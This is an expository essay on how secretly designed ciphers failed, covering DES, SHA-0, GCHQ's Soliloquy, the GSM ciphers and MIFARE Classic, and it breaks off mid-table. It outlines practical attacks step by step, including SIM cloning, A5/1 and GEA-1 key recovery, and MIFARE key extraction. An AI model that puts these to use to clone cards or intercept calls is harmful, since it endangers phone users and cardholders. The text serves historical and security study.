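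The NSA's influence on the key, by contrast, weakened the cipher. According to the agency's declassified history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. The compromise reduced the work of a brute-force search by a factor of 256, and a 48-bit key would have reduced it by a factor of 65,536.

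An agency that wanted to read some DES traffic while protecting American banks from everyone else might well have made these two choices, since the only attack they left was very expensive. George gave a more innocent explanation. He said the American government and banks were going to use the cipher, so it had to be "as good as advertised", and nobody had expected it to last long enough to need a longer key.

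Outsiders objected to the key length of DES before NBS adopted it. Whitfield Diffie and Hellman estimated that a machine with a million chips would cost $20 million and find a key in about a day, at roughly $5,000 per key. At a workshop in 1976, NBS officials answered that a search would take 17,000 years on their existing equipment, but this answer did not address a purpose-built machine. Most participants thought such a machine would take years to build and at least six months to search all the keys. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported that an overwhelming majority of the scientists consulted considered DES more than adequate for five to ten years.

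The standard stayed in use for much longer than that. By 2008, a search of all its keys would have taken about nine days at the speed Nohl and colleagues reached with their 64 chips. Users had extended the cipher's use by encrypting everything three times, until NIST replaced it in 2001 with the Advanced Encryption Standard, a cipher from a public competition.

The critics had been right about the key and, as far as anyone can tell, wrong about the trapdoor. They could calculate the cost of a key search, but could only guess at IBM's unpublished reasons. Withholding the design criteria kept the attack secret, but it also made an improvement look like sabotage. In the 1990s, the NSA tried to allay such suspicion by letting a few outside experts examine its secret cipher Skipjack.

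### An attack the designers had not guarded against

Coppersmith would not tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team knew of. His paper suggests that IBM had not found linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed in the early 1990s.

Matsui looked for sums of bits that agree too often or too rarely. In the fifth S-box, for example, the XOR of all four output bits matches the second input bit for only 12 of the 64 possible inputs, when it should match for about half. An attacker can chain such biases through the rounds and use them to estimate key bits from a large number of messages.

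IBM had a criterion against this kind of bias, but it applied only to single output bits. Coppersmith wrote that a stronger rule covering every combination of output bits would have made DES more resistant. As far as he could remember, the team had not used it. As a result, Matsui's attack needs about a tenth as much text as Biham and Shamir's. The attacker also only has to know the text, not choose it. Coppersmith still considered the attack harder in practice than searching for the key.

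The NSA may have known about linear cryptanalysis without telling IBM. But George said the agency had gained a great deal from outside work on DES. He said the NSA had more or less monopolised serious cryptography before DES gave other people a problem to work on. Although the NSA and IBM kept their best attack secret, the published cipher was a good enough target for outsiders to rediscover that attack and find another.

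### The unexplained correction of SHA

In the 1990s, the NSA corrected one of its own published designs, the Secure Hash Algorithm (SHA), and again kept its reasons secret. SHA is a hash function, which condenses a message of any length into a short value, in this case 160 bits. People use the value as a fingerprint, for instance in digital signatures, so it must be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two messages with the same value. Trying messages at random produces a collision after about 2^80 attempts.

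NIST published SHA as a standard in 1993. Two years later it replaced this version, now called SHA-0, with SHA-1 because the NSA had found a flaw, which it did not describe. The only change was to how SHA expands each message block from 16 32-bit words to 80. SHA-0 makes each new word by XORing earlier words together, and SHA-1 also rotates the result by one bit.

Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux published a likely reason for the rotation in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* (1998). Without it, each bit of a new word depends only on the bits in the same position in earlier words. An attacker can therefore confine a difference to a few bit positions and cancel its effects as they arise. Chabaud and Joux estimated that this would produce a collision in about 2^61 steps. Random trials would take roughly half a million times as many. Their method did not work on SHA-1, which strongly suggests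 that they had found the same flaw as the NSA or a closely related one.

The NSA found and repaired this mistake within two years, at least three years before outsiders could explain it. It published the repair without explaining it. That was enough for people adopting the new standard, but less useful to designers of other hash functions, who could see which operation the NSA had added but had to work out why. In 2005, however, Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu published an attack that finds collisions in the repaired function, SHA-1, faster than random trials.

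### GCHQ's Soliloquy

A large quantum computer, which would use quantum physics to solve certain problems much faster than ordinary machines, could factor the numbers that protect RSA, so cryptographers have looked for public-key schemes that would resist one. Many of their proposals use lattices, which are regular grids of points in a space with many dimensions. The owner of a private key knows a description of the grid that lets them find the point nearest to any given position by rounding, while everyone else has a description that makes this very hard.

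In the 2014 presentation *SOLILOQUY: A Cautionary Tale*, Campbell, Groves and Shepherd described a scheme of this kind that they and their colleagues at CESG, the protective arm of GCHQ, had designed in 2007. Its attraction was a small public key, of 3,000 to 10,000 bits according to The Register's *GCHQ boffins quantum-busted its OWN crypto primitive*.

Soliloquy uses a number system with many coefficients, but a smaller version with only two shows how it works. The smaller version uses numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are whole numbers.

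1. The recipient picks a small secret number, such as 5 + √2. Multiplying it by 5 − √2 gives the prime 23, which is the public key. A fixed rule yields a whole number that can stand in for √2, here 18, because 18^2 mod 23 is 2.
2. The sender writes the message as a small number, such as 1 + √2. He replaces √2 with 18 and sends the result, 19.
3. The recipient divides 19 by 5 + √2, which gives about 4.13 − 0.83√2, and rounds this to 4 − √2. Multiplying back by 5 + √2 gives 18 − √2. He subtracts this from 19 and has the message, 1 + √2.

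The multiples of 5 + √2 form the lattice. The recipient has found the multiple closest to 19, and the message is the small gap between them. His rounding works because the secret number is small.

An attacker who knows the public key can try to recover the secret number in two stages. He first looks for any number that has the same multiples as the secret one, such as 45 + 32√2, and then reduces it to a small one. Here 45 + 32√2 is 5 + √2 multiplied three times by 1 + √2. Multiplying by 1 + √2 leaves the set of multiples unchanged because 1 + √2 is a unit, a number whose reciprocal, here √2 − 1, belongs to the same number system. The attacker divides by 1 + √2 until the number is as small as possible, which gives the private key, 5 + √2.

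Both stages seemed difficult when the numbers had many coefficients. Campbell and colleagues had believed for several years that even a quantum computer could not carry out the first stage, because the known algorithms were practical only when the number system was small. Between 2010 and 2013 they developed a quantum algorithm that could. Roughly, it repeatedly turns the public key into a quantum state that identifies a hidden lattice, and measures that state. An ordinary computer then reconstructs the lattice and the private key from the measurements.

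The second stage is trivial in the miniature because there is only one basic unit. Soliloquy's number system has many, and the attacker has to find the right combination of them. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, so the possible combinations form another lattice, in which he again has to find a nearest point. The best general methods for this take exponential time. But Soliloquy used a cyclotomic number system, one built from a root of z^n = 1, and mathematicians have long known a formula for units in such systems, (z^k − 1)/(z − 1). These units happen to give a convenient description of the lattice, so the attacker can find the point by rounding, much as the recipient does.

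GCHQ abandoned Soliloquy in early 2013, before recommending it to anyone. Its designers found the fatal attack themselves and accepted the result, so the closed group did correct its own error, but slowly. They took several years to develop the scheme and several more to assess it. Campbell and colleagues saw this as a reason for outside review, writing that each of the many new kinds of quantum-resistant cryptography then being proposed needed a thorough and independent assessment.

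### How outsiders completed the attack

GCHQ presented the attack in October 2014 at a meeting of the European standards body ETSI. By then, public researchers had proposed schemes with the same weakness. In 2010 Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren presented one for fully homomorphic encryption, which lets people calculate with enciphered data without deciphering it. Bernstein (2015) started an online discussion, *Soliloquy*, in February of that year and wrote there that he could see no relevant difference between the scheme's keys and GCHQ's. The attack also worked against a 2013 proposal by Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and Shai Halevi for multilinear maps, a building block for more ambitious cryptography.

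Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had been warning about number systems with this much structure, did not believe the attack at first. GCHQ's slides presented the second stage as a "simplifying assumption", and he dismissed it as silly until his colleague Oded Regev explained that GCHQ had a plausible method for it. Chris Peikert, a specialist in lattices, replied in Bernstein's discussion that every expert he had talked to had also been sceptical, because GCHQ had left out nearly all the details. With some help from the GCHQ team, Peikert and others confirmed that the method worked, even for very large lattices. Ronald Cramer, Léo Ducas, Peikert and Regev then published a full analysis of the second stage, *Recovering Short Generators of Principal Ideals in Cyclotomic Rings* (2016). Other academics, among them Jean-François Biasse and Fang Song, had worked out a quantum algorithm for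 the first stage.

Peikert openly acknowledged the failure of public researchers. He and several others had considered the technique behind the second stage and given it up, without noticing that it becomes devastating when the attacker knows that a small secret number exists. All the parts of the attack were therefore public, but almost nobody saw how to combine them.

Once outsiders had GCHQ's idea, however, they quickly learned things that its slides did not contain. Campbell and colleagues still believed that Soliloquy was secure against ordinary computers. Four months after the presentation, Bernstein pointed out that ordinary computers can carry out the first stage of the attack in less than exponential time, and that the second stage needs no quantum computer. Soliloquy was therefore much weaker against ordinary computers than its designers thought, though an attack would still have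 been slow.

They also worked out which other schemes were at risk. Peikert estimated that at least 90% of the papers on lattice schemes in leading venues over the previous decade used schemes with a proof that anyone who can break them can also solve the hardest cases of a more general lattice problem. Soliloquy and the two public schemes had no such proof, and the attack did not carry over to schemes that did. Peikert concluded that the weakness came mainly from guaranteeing a small secret number, and would probably appear in other number systems. Bernstein disagreed, arguing that nobody knew how to find a convenient set of units quickly in other systems, and that designers should avoid cyclotomic ones. According to the Benton Institute's *A Tricky Path to Quantum-Safe Encryption*, two teams spent about a year sorting the schemes that quantum computers could break from those that still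 seemed safe. This mattered for NIST's later public competition to choose quantum-resistant standards, because several of the leading candidates used lattices.

### The delay in publishing

GCHQ waited more than a year and a half after dropping Soliloquy before it told anyone outside the agency. Bernstein (2022) objected when somebody on Twitter credited GCHQ with releasing the attack. In his view, GCHQ had suppressed the attack until the public already had the quantum algorithm, knew that it applied to lattices, and lacked only the observation about units. He also said that GCHQ had never explained why it published when it did.

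The agency has a reasonable defence. It had no obligation to publish, and doing so revealed its own failed design. The observation about units was the part that the experts had overlooked, and Bernstein conceded that the public could easily have missed it for many years. The agency may have spent some of the delay checking a complicated result. The harm to users was probably small, since the affected schemes were research proposals and nobody had a quantum computer capable of running the attack.

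GCHQ's silence mainly harmed researchers, who spent time extending schemes that GCHQ had reason to think were broken. The harm would have been much greater if a company had put one of these schemes into products meant to last for decades. GCHQ could not rule this out while it kept quiet, because it did not control what outsiders built.

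## The secret ciphers of GSM mobile phones

GCHQ dropped Soliloquy before anyone relied on it. The designers of GSM, the European standard for second-generation (2G) mobile phones, also kept their ciphers secret, but more than 200 million people were using them by the time outsiders could examine the exact designs.

Earlier mobile phones had practically no security. Eavesdroppers could listen to calls, and criminals copied the identity of a phone to make calls at its owner's expense. GSM therefore needed to let the network recognise its paying customers and to encrypt the radio link between the phone and the antenna. Barkan, Biham and Keller explain in *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* that the political climate of the 1980s did not allow civilians to use strong cryptography, so the designers tried only to match the security of a fixed telephone line.

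### The SIM card and its secret algorithms

Every GSM customer has a SIM card, whose chip holds a secret key, usually of 128 bits. The operator keeps a copy. They use it as follows:

1. The network sends the phone a random number of 128 bits, called the challenge.
2. The SIM card combines the challenge with its secret key and calculates a 32-bit response and a 64-bit session key.
3. The phone sends back the response. The network does the same calculation and accepts the phone if the results match.
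4. The phone and the network encrypt the call with the session key, which they never have to transmit.

The GSM standard was public, but it left the algorithm for step 2 to the operators. *Contentious expertise* (Jørgensen, 2022) reports that nearly all of them used COMP128, an algorithm from Deutsche Telekom that the industry's GSM Association supplied only under a non-disclosure agreement. For step 4, phones had the cipher A5/1 and a weaker one for export, A5/2. GPRS, which later brought the internet to GSM phones, had its own secret ciphers, GEA-1 and GEA-2, from the European standards body ETSI. The designers of A5/3, a newer cipher for calls, published it.

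| Algorithm | Designed | Design became known | First public attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP128 | by 1988 | leaked by 1997, published 1998 | 1998 |
| A5/1 | 1987 | outline leaked 1994, reverse engineered 1999 | 1994 |
| A5/2 | late 1980s | reverse engineered 1999 | 1999 |
| GEA-1 | 1998 | partial leak 2011, full analysis 2021 | 2021 |
| GEA-2 | about 1998 | 2021 | 2021 |
| A5/3 | 2002 | published 2002 | by 2009, theoretical |

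### Cloning a SIM card

In early 1997, John Young, who ran a website for leaked documents, received a 1988 paper describing COMP128. Marc Briceno, director of the Smartcard Developer Association, a small group of programmers, pieced together the full algorithm from leaked and public documents and several SIM cards. He then called in Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, two cryptographers at Berkeley. They found a serious flaw within a day, according to American Banker's *Smart Cards*, and the group announced it on 13 April 1998.

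COMP128 mixes the challenge with the key too slowly. Early in the calculation, each part of the input affects only a few other parts. An attacker can therefore vary two bytes of the challenge, keeping the rest fixed, until two different challenges produce the same output. Whether such a collision occurs depends on only two bytes of the key. The attacker tries all 65,536 values of these two bytes and keeps the one that would produce the collision. Repeating this for all eight pairs of bytes reveals the whole key and requires testing about 2^19 possibilities, instead of the 2^128 that a brute-force search would have to cover.

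Goldberg (1998), in *Re*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, said the attack needed about 175,000 queries to the card. His card reader managed 6.25 a second, so the attack took just under eight hours. It worked on more than 90% of keys. Operators could have limited themselves to the strongest keys, but he guessed that even these could be broken after about 1.4 million queries, or two and a half days. The next day Bogk (1998), a reader of the list, reported in *Re* that he had programmed the attack from this description but had not yet tried it on a real card. By the end of the month the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker group, had cloned the SIM card of a journalist from *Der Spiegel* and made a call at his expense.

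The operators played down the danger. George Schmitt, the president of the American operator Omnipoint, praised the researchers' work but told the *New York Times* that "we're not at any risk of fraud". He had a point, because an attacker needed physical access to the card for hours, and older analogue phones were much easier to clone. However, the Chaos Computer Club pointed out that a dishonest shopkeeper could copy a card before selling it. Barkan and colleagues later wrote that an attacker with a fake antenna could collect the card's responses over the air within a few hours.

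The GSM Association responded with two replacements, COMP128/2 and COMP128/3, and kept these secret as well, but they eventually leaked. The third-generation standard, UMTS, recommended a public algorithm called MILENAGE instead. Jørgensen would have liked to credit the hackers with this change, but found that a security committee for the new standard had already seen an advantage in public algorithms in 1997, a year before the attack.

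### Ten key bits that were always zero

COMP128 also produces the 64-bit session key for encrypting calls, and Briceno noticed that ten of the key's bits were always zero. This reduced the search from 2^64 keys to 2^54. At the speed of the 64-chip array that Nohl and colleagues built for smart cards, the smaller search takes about two days instead of about six years.

Markoff (1998) reported in *Researchers Crack Code In Cell Phones* that Briceno could think of no reason for the zeros except deliberate weakening. Phil Karn, an engineer at Qualcomm, which sold a rival to GSM, agreed. Stewart Baker, a former lawyer for the NSA, replied that there might be other reasons and that "speculation is easy, and it never dies".

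Later evidence supports Briceno. The GSM Association issued COMP128/2 after newspapers had reported the ten zeros, but when the algorithm leaked, it had the same zeros. A mistake would have been easy to correct by then. Jørgensen also cites participants in the original negotiations, who said that the first proposal was for a 128-bit key and that several security agencies had intervened to shorten it to 64 bits. The zeros shortened the key further, and customers could not detect this while COMP128 was secret.

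### How A5/1 works

A5/1 is a stream cipher, which turns the session key into a long sequence of random-looking bits called the keystream. The phone XORs the keystream with the message, and the network XORs the result with the same keystream to recover the message. An attacker who knows part of a message can XOR it with the encrypted version to find that part of the keystream. Most attacks on A5/1 start with a known piece of keystream and work back to the key.

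The cipher has three shift registers, which are rows of 19, 22 and 23 bits. To move a register one step, the phone XORs a few bits from fixed positions, shifts the row by one place, dropping the bit at the end, and writes the XOR into the gap at the other end. After each step, the phone XORs the three end bits to get the next bit of the keystream.

A5/1 moves its three registers irregularly. If all three moved at every step, each keystream bit would be an XOR of key bits, and an attacker could find the key by solving linear equations. Each register has a clocking bit near its middle, and only the registers whose clocking bit agrees with the majority move. If the three clocking bits are 0, 1 and 1, the majority is 1, so the second and third registers move and the first stays where it is. On average, a register moves in three steps out of four.

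A call consists of short frames, one every 4.6 milliseconds. For each frame, the phone mixes the session key and the public frame number into the registers, runs them for 100 steps without using the output, and then produces 228 bits of keystream, half for each direction of the call.

### Faster attacks on A5/1

An approximate description of A5/1 leaked in 1994, and Ross Anderson and Michael Roe proposed an attack on it the same year. An attacker guesses the 41 bits in the two shorter registers and works out the third register from the keystream. Extra guesses about the clocking bring the total to about 2^45 steps. *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC* (Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner, 2000) estimated that the attack would take an ordinary computer more than a month per key. By then Briceno had recovered the exact design from a phone, and the GSM organisation had confirmed it was correct.

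Biryukov and colleagues moved most of the work to a preparation stage that an attacker carries out only once. In this stage, he stores a table of many possible states of the three registers and the keystream each would produce. During a call, the cipher passes through millions of states. If the keystream matches an entry in the table, the attacker knows the state at that moment and can run the cipher backwards to the key.

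With 150 gigabytes of disk space, an attacker can store about 2^35 states, and two minutes of conversation contain about 2^22 usable ones. A match becomes likely when the product of these numbers reaches the number of possible states, 2^64. The product is only 2^57, so the basic method falls short by a factor of about 100. Biryukov and colleagues made up the difference by storing states that are unusually likely to occur, since A5/1's irregular movement leads to some states by many routes and to others by none. They also stored only states whose keystream begins with a chosen 16-bit pattern, so the attacker has to read the slow disk only when this pattern appears. Such states were easy to generate directly because the clocking bits were poorly placed.

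The attack required 2^48 preparation steps, which the researchers sampled instead of running in full. After this preparation, one version of the attack needed two minutes of keystream and found the key in about a second. Another needed two seconds of keystream and several minutes of computing.

Other researchers reduced the requirements further. *A Real-World Attack Breaking A5/1 within Hours* (Gendrullis, Novotny and Rupp, 2008) described a machine that needed only 64 bits of keystream and about seven hours. *Cryptanalysis of A5/1* (Schneier, 2008) discussed a passive attack that took 30 minutes with about $1,000 of hardware. A group called The Hackers Choice said it had computed a complete set of tables, but did not release them.

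In December 2009 Karsten Nohl and Chris Paget released a set of tables for decrypting GSM calls. According to *GSM encryption crack made public* (Willis, 2010), about 40 computers with ordinary graphics cards had produced them in three months. The tables filled two terabytes and allowed almost immediate decryption. The attacker still needed some known text, but the first encrypted message of a call usually consisted mostly of the same padding, according to *Attacking phone privacy* (Nohl, 2010). The GSM Association answered that capturing a call was complex in practice, but Willis put the price of the necessary radio equipment at less than $3,000.

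### A5/2 and the shared session key

The designers of A5/2 deliberately made it weaker than A5/1 because export rules restricted A5/1. In 2000, A5/2 served about 100 million customers, compared with 130 million for A5/1. It has a fourth register of 17 bits, which alone controls how the other three move. The phone always sets one of these bits to 1 at the start, so the registers can move in only 2^16 different patterns. Goldberg and Wagner announced an attack of about 2^16 steps in 1999, the year Briceno recovered the design. *Re* (Grigg, 2003) quotes a 2003 discussion in which Wagner compared A5/2 to DES with a 17-bit key.

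His attack was awkward to carry out, however, because the attacker had to know two pieces of a call about six seconds apart. In 2003 Barkan, Biham and Keller published an attack that did not require knowing any of the conversation. GSM phones add error-correcting bits to a message before encrypting it, which creates fixed relations between message bits. If three message bits always XOR to 0, for example, the XOR of the three encrypted bits equals the XOR of the three keystream bits, because the message bits cancel out. Barkan and colleagues used many such relations to set up equations for the contents of the registers. With a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call, they could find the key in less than a second on a personal computer.

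The same researchers showed that A5/2 also endangered people who never used it. A phone uses the same session key whichever cipher the network selects. An attacker can record a call encrypted with A5/1 and later approach the phone with a fake antenna. He repeats the original challenge, so the SIM card calculates the original session key, and asks the phone to encrypt with A5/2. He breaks A5/2, learns the key and deciphers the recording. This also works against A5/3, however strong that cipher is. GPRS, which carries mobile data, uses separate challenges, but he can replay one in an ordinary call to obtain the key for the data.

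### The hidden weakness of GEA-1

GEA-1 stayed secret for longer. An anonymous source gave the descriptions of GEA-1 and GEA-2 to a group of European cryptographers, who published their analysis in 2021. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues (2022) explained in a later talk, *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2*, how GEA-1's 64-bit key provided only about 40 bits of security.

GEA-1 has three registers, A, B and C, of 31, 32 and 33 bits. All three step on every clock cycle, and a more complicated function calculates an output bit from each. The keystream is the XOR of the three outputs. For each frame, the phone scrambles the key and some public values into a 64-bit seed, then feeds the seed into all three registers, starting at a different position in the seed for each.

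Registers A and C together hold 64 bits but have only 2^40 possible joint states, instead of the expected 2^64 or nearly that many. In a smaller example, a four-bit seed, s1 to s4, fills two registers of two bits each. The first register receives s1 and s2 ⊕ s3, and the second receives s1 ⊕ s2 ⊕ s3 and s4. Each register can take all four values, so neither looks suspicious alone. But the first bit of the second register is always the XOR of the two bits in the first, which leaves eight joint states instead of 16. In GEA-1, 24 independent relations of this kind hold between A and C, and each halves the number of joint states.

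An attacker can use them as follows:

1. He obtains 65 bits of keystream, for instance from predictable headers in the data.
2. He calculates the output of B for each of its 2^32 states and stores the results in a table.
3. He goes through the 2^40 joint states of A and C, XORs their outputs with the keystream, and looks up the result in the table.
4. A match gives him the contents of all three registers, and he runs the loading process backwards to find the session key.

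The attack takes about 2^40 steps and originally needed 44 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers ran it on a cluster. Amzaleg and Dinur cut the memory to about four megabytes in *Refined Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Ciphers GEA-1 and GEA-2* and found keys on a laptop in 2.5 hours on average. If A and C had been independent, the attack would have been no faster than trying every key.

### Testing for a deliberate weakness

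Beierle and colleagues tested whether the relations could have arisen by chance. They generated a million random designs of the same type, with different registers and starting positions, and counted the joint states of the two registers. The worst design had 2^55 joint states, a loss of nine bits, compared with 2^40 for GEA-1, a loss of 24 bits.

Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) compares the odds to getting all six numbers right in the German lottery twice in a row, or about one in 200 trillion. A million trials can show with reasonable confidence only that the probability is below about one in 300,000, so the lower figure must be an extrapolation from how quickly bad designs became rare. The researchers also chose to test this property because they had already found it in GEA-1, which makes any coincidence look more surprising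 than it is. Even with both objections, the odds are too low for chance to be a plausible explanation.

The test result is also consistent with the documents. The design requirements stated that the algorithm should be "generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions". From 1998, the year GEA-1 was designed, France allowed the export of cryptography with 40-bit security, which is the level GEA-1 provides. GEA-2 has no such relations between any two of its registers, so its designers evidently knew how to avoid them.

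### Slow repairs

Phones continued to support A5/2 for eight years after the 1999 attack. According to *A brief history on the withdrawal of the A5/2 ciphering algorithm in GSM*, a blog post that draws on dozens of meeting reports, the industry recognised the problem only in August 2003, after the attack by Barkan and colleagues. Its security groups began discussing the cipher's removal in 2004 and completed the removal in 2007. Some North American operators resisted longest, which is odd because they should always have had access to A5/1.

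A replacement for A5/1 took even longer to reach customers. The industry specified A5/3 in 2002, but five years later hardly any network equipment supported it. Phone makers and network suppliers did not test their equipment together until November 2009, a month before Nohl and Paget released their tables. The GSM Association did not consider withdrawing COMP128 until 12 years after the first practical attacks on it.

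ETSI banned GEA-1 from new phones in 2013, two years after Nohl and Luca Melette partly analysed it. Not all manufacturers complied. Beierle and colleagues still found GEA-1 in phones such as the iPhone 8 and the Galaxy S9, and one operator sometimes used it. Before publishing, the researchers informed the GSM Association and ETSI, which added a test to check that new phones do not support GEA-1. ETSI also decided to remove GEA-2, but phones still had to include it in 2022 because several parties had to agree to the change.

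By 2022 some countries had switched off their 2G networks. France had not, and phones elsewhere could fall back on 2G where nothing better was available. Beierle and colleagues list withdrawal dates for A5/2 and GEA-1, but none for A5/1. The data ciphers were by then much less of a danger, because most websites and apps added their own encryption, so an eavesdropper on GPRS would learn mainly who was communicating with whom. In the early 2000s, most GPRS traffic had no other protection.

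### What publication would have prevented

In their talk *Golbal System for Mobile Communications*, Briceno and Goldberg (1999) blamed secrecy for the state of GSM's ciphers and traced the "severe design flaws" to a fundamentally flawed design procedure. Their explanation is convincing for some of the weaknesses, but export rules, deliberate concealment and honest mistakes all played a part, and publication would have affected each differently.

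Publishing the GSM ciphers would not have lifted the export rules. TLS, the protocol that protects websites, had openly documented export ciphers that were also weak, and years later the Logjam attack exploited servers that still supported them. But buyers of an open 40-bit cipher at least know what they are getting. GEA-1 had a 64-bit key, which made it look stronger than it was, and operators used it even in countries to which the restrictions did not apply.

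Secretly weakening a cipher depends much more on keeping its design secret. Once Briceno had COMP128, he could see that ten bits were zero, and anyone with a description of GEA-1 can count the joint states of its registers on a computer. Designers who expected publication would have had to declare these reductions, leave them out or find a better way to hide them. The same applies to a weakened cipher for the police radio system TETRA.

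The cloning flaw in COMP128 was probably an honest mistake. Jørgensen points out that an agency that listens to calls gains nothing from weak authentication, because it wants to know who is speaking. Two outsiders found the flaw within a day, so a public review before the first commercial network opened in 1992 would very likely have found it too. It is less clear whether public review would have improved A5/1, whose 64 bits of internal state limited its strength from the start. An attack appeared in the same year that the cipher's outline leaked, so publication in 1987 would probably have exposed the weakness early, but the agencies that had insisted on a short key might still have blocked a stronger cipher.

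GEA-2 shows no sign of sabotage. An attacker who knows a complete frame of 12,800 bits can break it in about 2^45 steps, which takes four months on a server. With 1,100 known bits, Amzaleg and Dinur's attack needs about 2^54 steps. Their methods build on research from well after the late 1990s, so early reviewers might have missed them.

The shared session key is the best counterexample to Briceno and Goldberg's explanation. It was in the public part of the GSM standard, so anyone could read that every cipher would receive the same key. Yet Barkan and colleagues described the attack only in 2003, more than ten years after the first networks opened. The secrecy of A5/2 may have contributed to the delay, since outsiders did not know until 1999 how easily they could break it, but the attack still took four more years to appear.

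A5/3 had a published design, based on a cipher called KASUMI, and outsiders attacked it. In January 2010 a reader of Willis's article posted the abstract of a new attack on the full KASUMI, which recovered its 128-bit key in less than two hours on a single computer. The attack requires messages encrypted under four keys that are related in a known way, which an eavesdropper on phone calls would not normally have. The researchers found no comparable attack on MISTY, the older public cipher on which KASUMI was based, and concluded that the designers' changes had made it much weaker. Publication did not prevent this design mistake, but it allowed outsiders to find and explain it. Publication also did not fix the problem of the shared session key, which GSM kept when it adopted A5/3. While operators prepared to introduce the new cipher, an attacker could still make a phone fall back to A5/1 and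 recover the key from there.

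## The secret ciphers of smart cards and car keys

Export rules and intelligence agencies contributed to the secrecy of the GSM ciphers, but makers of contactless cards and electronic car keys kept their ciphers secret mostly out of commercial habit. A contactless card has a chip and an antenna, and draws its power from the radio field of a reader, such as a station gate or an office door lock. Meijer (2016) writes in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards Extended* that companies in the 1990s commonly invented their own protocols for such products, and sometimes their own ciphers.

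Philips, whose chip division later became NXP, introduced the best-known of these cards, MIFARE Classic, in the mid-1990s. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues, 2008) cites NXP's figures of more than a billion MIFARE cards sold and about 200 million Classic cards in use, covering some 85% of the contactless smart card market. London's Oyster card and the Dutch OV-chipkaart used it for fares, and many offices used it for access passes. The card's memory is divided into sectors, each with two secret 48-bit keys, and a reader has to prove that it holds a key before it can use the sector. Anyone who learns the keys can copy the card, or restore it to an earlier state after spending the credit on it.

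The card's secret cipher, CRYPTO1, is a stream cipher with one 48-bit shift register, similar to those in A5/1. At each step, a filter function turns 20 of the 48 bits into one bit of keystream. The register starts with the key, and the card then mixes in its serial number and two random numbers, one from the card and one from the reader. The cipher's circuit took about 400 logic gates, while the smallest known circuit for the Advanced Encryption Standard took 3,400. The chip cost about half a euro, and cards with longer keys and established ciphers cost at least twice as much.

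### Photographs of a chip and recordings of its traffic

Nohl and colleagues recovered most of the design from the chip itself, with ordinary equipment:

1. They dissolved the plastic card in acetone, which took half an hour and left the bare chip.
2. They polished away its six layers one at a time, photographed each through an optical microscope, and joined the pictures with software for panorama photographs.
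3. The chip had several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types. Once they had marked one gate of a type, a program found the others, in under ten minutes for the whole chip.
4. They looked for a 48-bit register with many XOR gates and found it in a corner. Next to it was a circuit with an output but no input, which turned out to be the random number generator.
5. They traced the wires between these gates by hand, and caught their mistakes with statistical tests.

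The photographs did not show in what order the key and the serial number enter the register. The team worked this out by changing both and noting which altered pairs a reader still accepted. Nohl and Henryk Plötz announced their results in December 2007 but held back the filter function.

A group at Radboud University in Nijmegen recovered the filter function without opening a chip. They built a device for about €40 that could imitate a card, and used it with a reader whose key they had set themselves. By choosing the numbers the device sent, they could put the reader's register into any state they liked. They then changed one bit of that state. If the reader's first encrypted bit also changed, the filter function had to depend on the bit they had changed. This gave them the 20 input positions. A description of Hitag2, another cipher from the same company, was already on the internet, and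 from it they guessed that five small tables each read four bits and a sixth table combines the five results. They tried all 16 inputs to each small table, which confirmed the guess and filled in the tables.

The Radboud group still benefited from Nohl and Plötz's work. It called their presentation a great stimulus and took the register's feedback rule from them.

### From 44,000 years to less than a second

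While CRYPTO1 was secret, an attacker could test a key only by trying it on a real card or reader. *A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic* (De Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia, 2008) puts each attempt at five milliseconds, so trying all 2^48 keys would take more than 44,000 years. Secrecy therefore gave real protection against a brute-force search. Once the design was known, an attacker could record two exchanges and then search for the key without the card or reader, in under an hour with Nohl and colleagues' chips.

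The card's random numbers were weak whether or not the cipher was secret. They were 32 bits long, but a 16-bit register generated them, so only 65,535 were possible. The register also restarted from the same state whenever the card powered up, so the number depended only on how long the reader waited before requesting it. De Koning Gans and his co-authors exploited this weakness before anyone in their group knew the cipher. They recorded a transaction, made the card repeat its random number, and replayed the reader's messages, so the card produced the same keystream. By flipping bits in an encrypted command, they made the card send data they already knew. This revealed the keystream, which they used to decrypt the recording and change the data on the card.

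The fastest attack exploits the filter function, which reads only odd-numbered positions of the register, from 9 to 47. The contents move one place per step. One step later, the function therefore reads the bits that started in positions 10, 12 and so on up to 48, and after two steps those from 11, 13 and so on up to 49. Because the two halves of the register never meet in the filter function, an attacker can search them separately:

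1. He lists every combination of 20 bits that would produce the first keystream bit. There are 2^19, or about half a million.
2. Two steps later, the function reads 19 of the same bits and one new one. He tries both values of the new bit and deletes the entries that contradict the keystream. On average he deletes as many as he adds, so the list stays about the same length.
3. He makes a second list in the same way from the keystream bits in between.
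4. The register's feedback rule connects the two halves. He sorts both lists by the values that this rule compares and keeps the pairs that match.
5. He runs the register backwards to its initial state, which is the key.

Garcia and colleagues needed only one or two failed attempts to log in to a genuine reader, and no card at all.

A thief might prefer to attack only the card, away from cameras and guards. The designers had tried to prevent this by making the card reveal nothing about the key until the reader had proved that it had the key. But the card mishandled parity bits, the check bits that follow each byte. If a false reader sent nonsense and the parity bits happened to be right, about once in 256 attempts, the card replied with an encrypted error code. Before encryption, the code was always the same four bits, so each reply revealed four bits of keystream. Courtois, in *The Dark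 Side of Security by Obscurity* (2009), turned this into an attack with about 300 queries. Garcia and three colleagues had found the same flaw independently. Courtois also found cards that sent the error code every time, including those used on public transport in Kiev. They were apparently unlicensed copies, and he could not otherwise tell them apart from the originals.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Time |
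|---|---|---|
| Trying keys without knowing the cipher | a card or reader | over 44,000 years |
| Brute force with the cipher known | two recorded exchanges, 64 chips | under 50 minutes |
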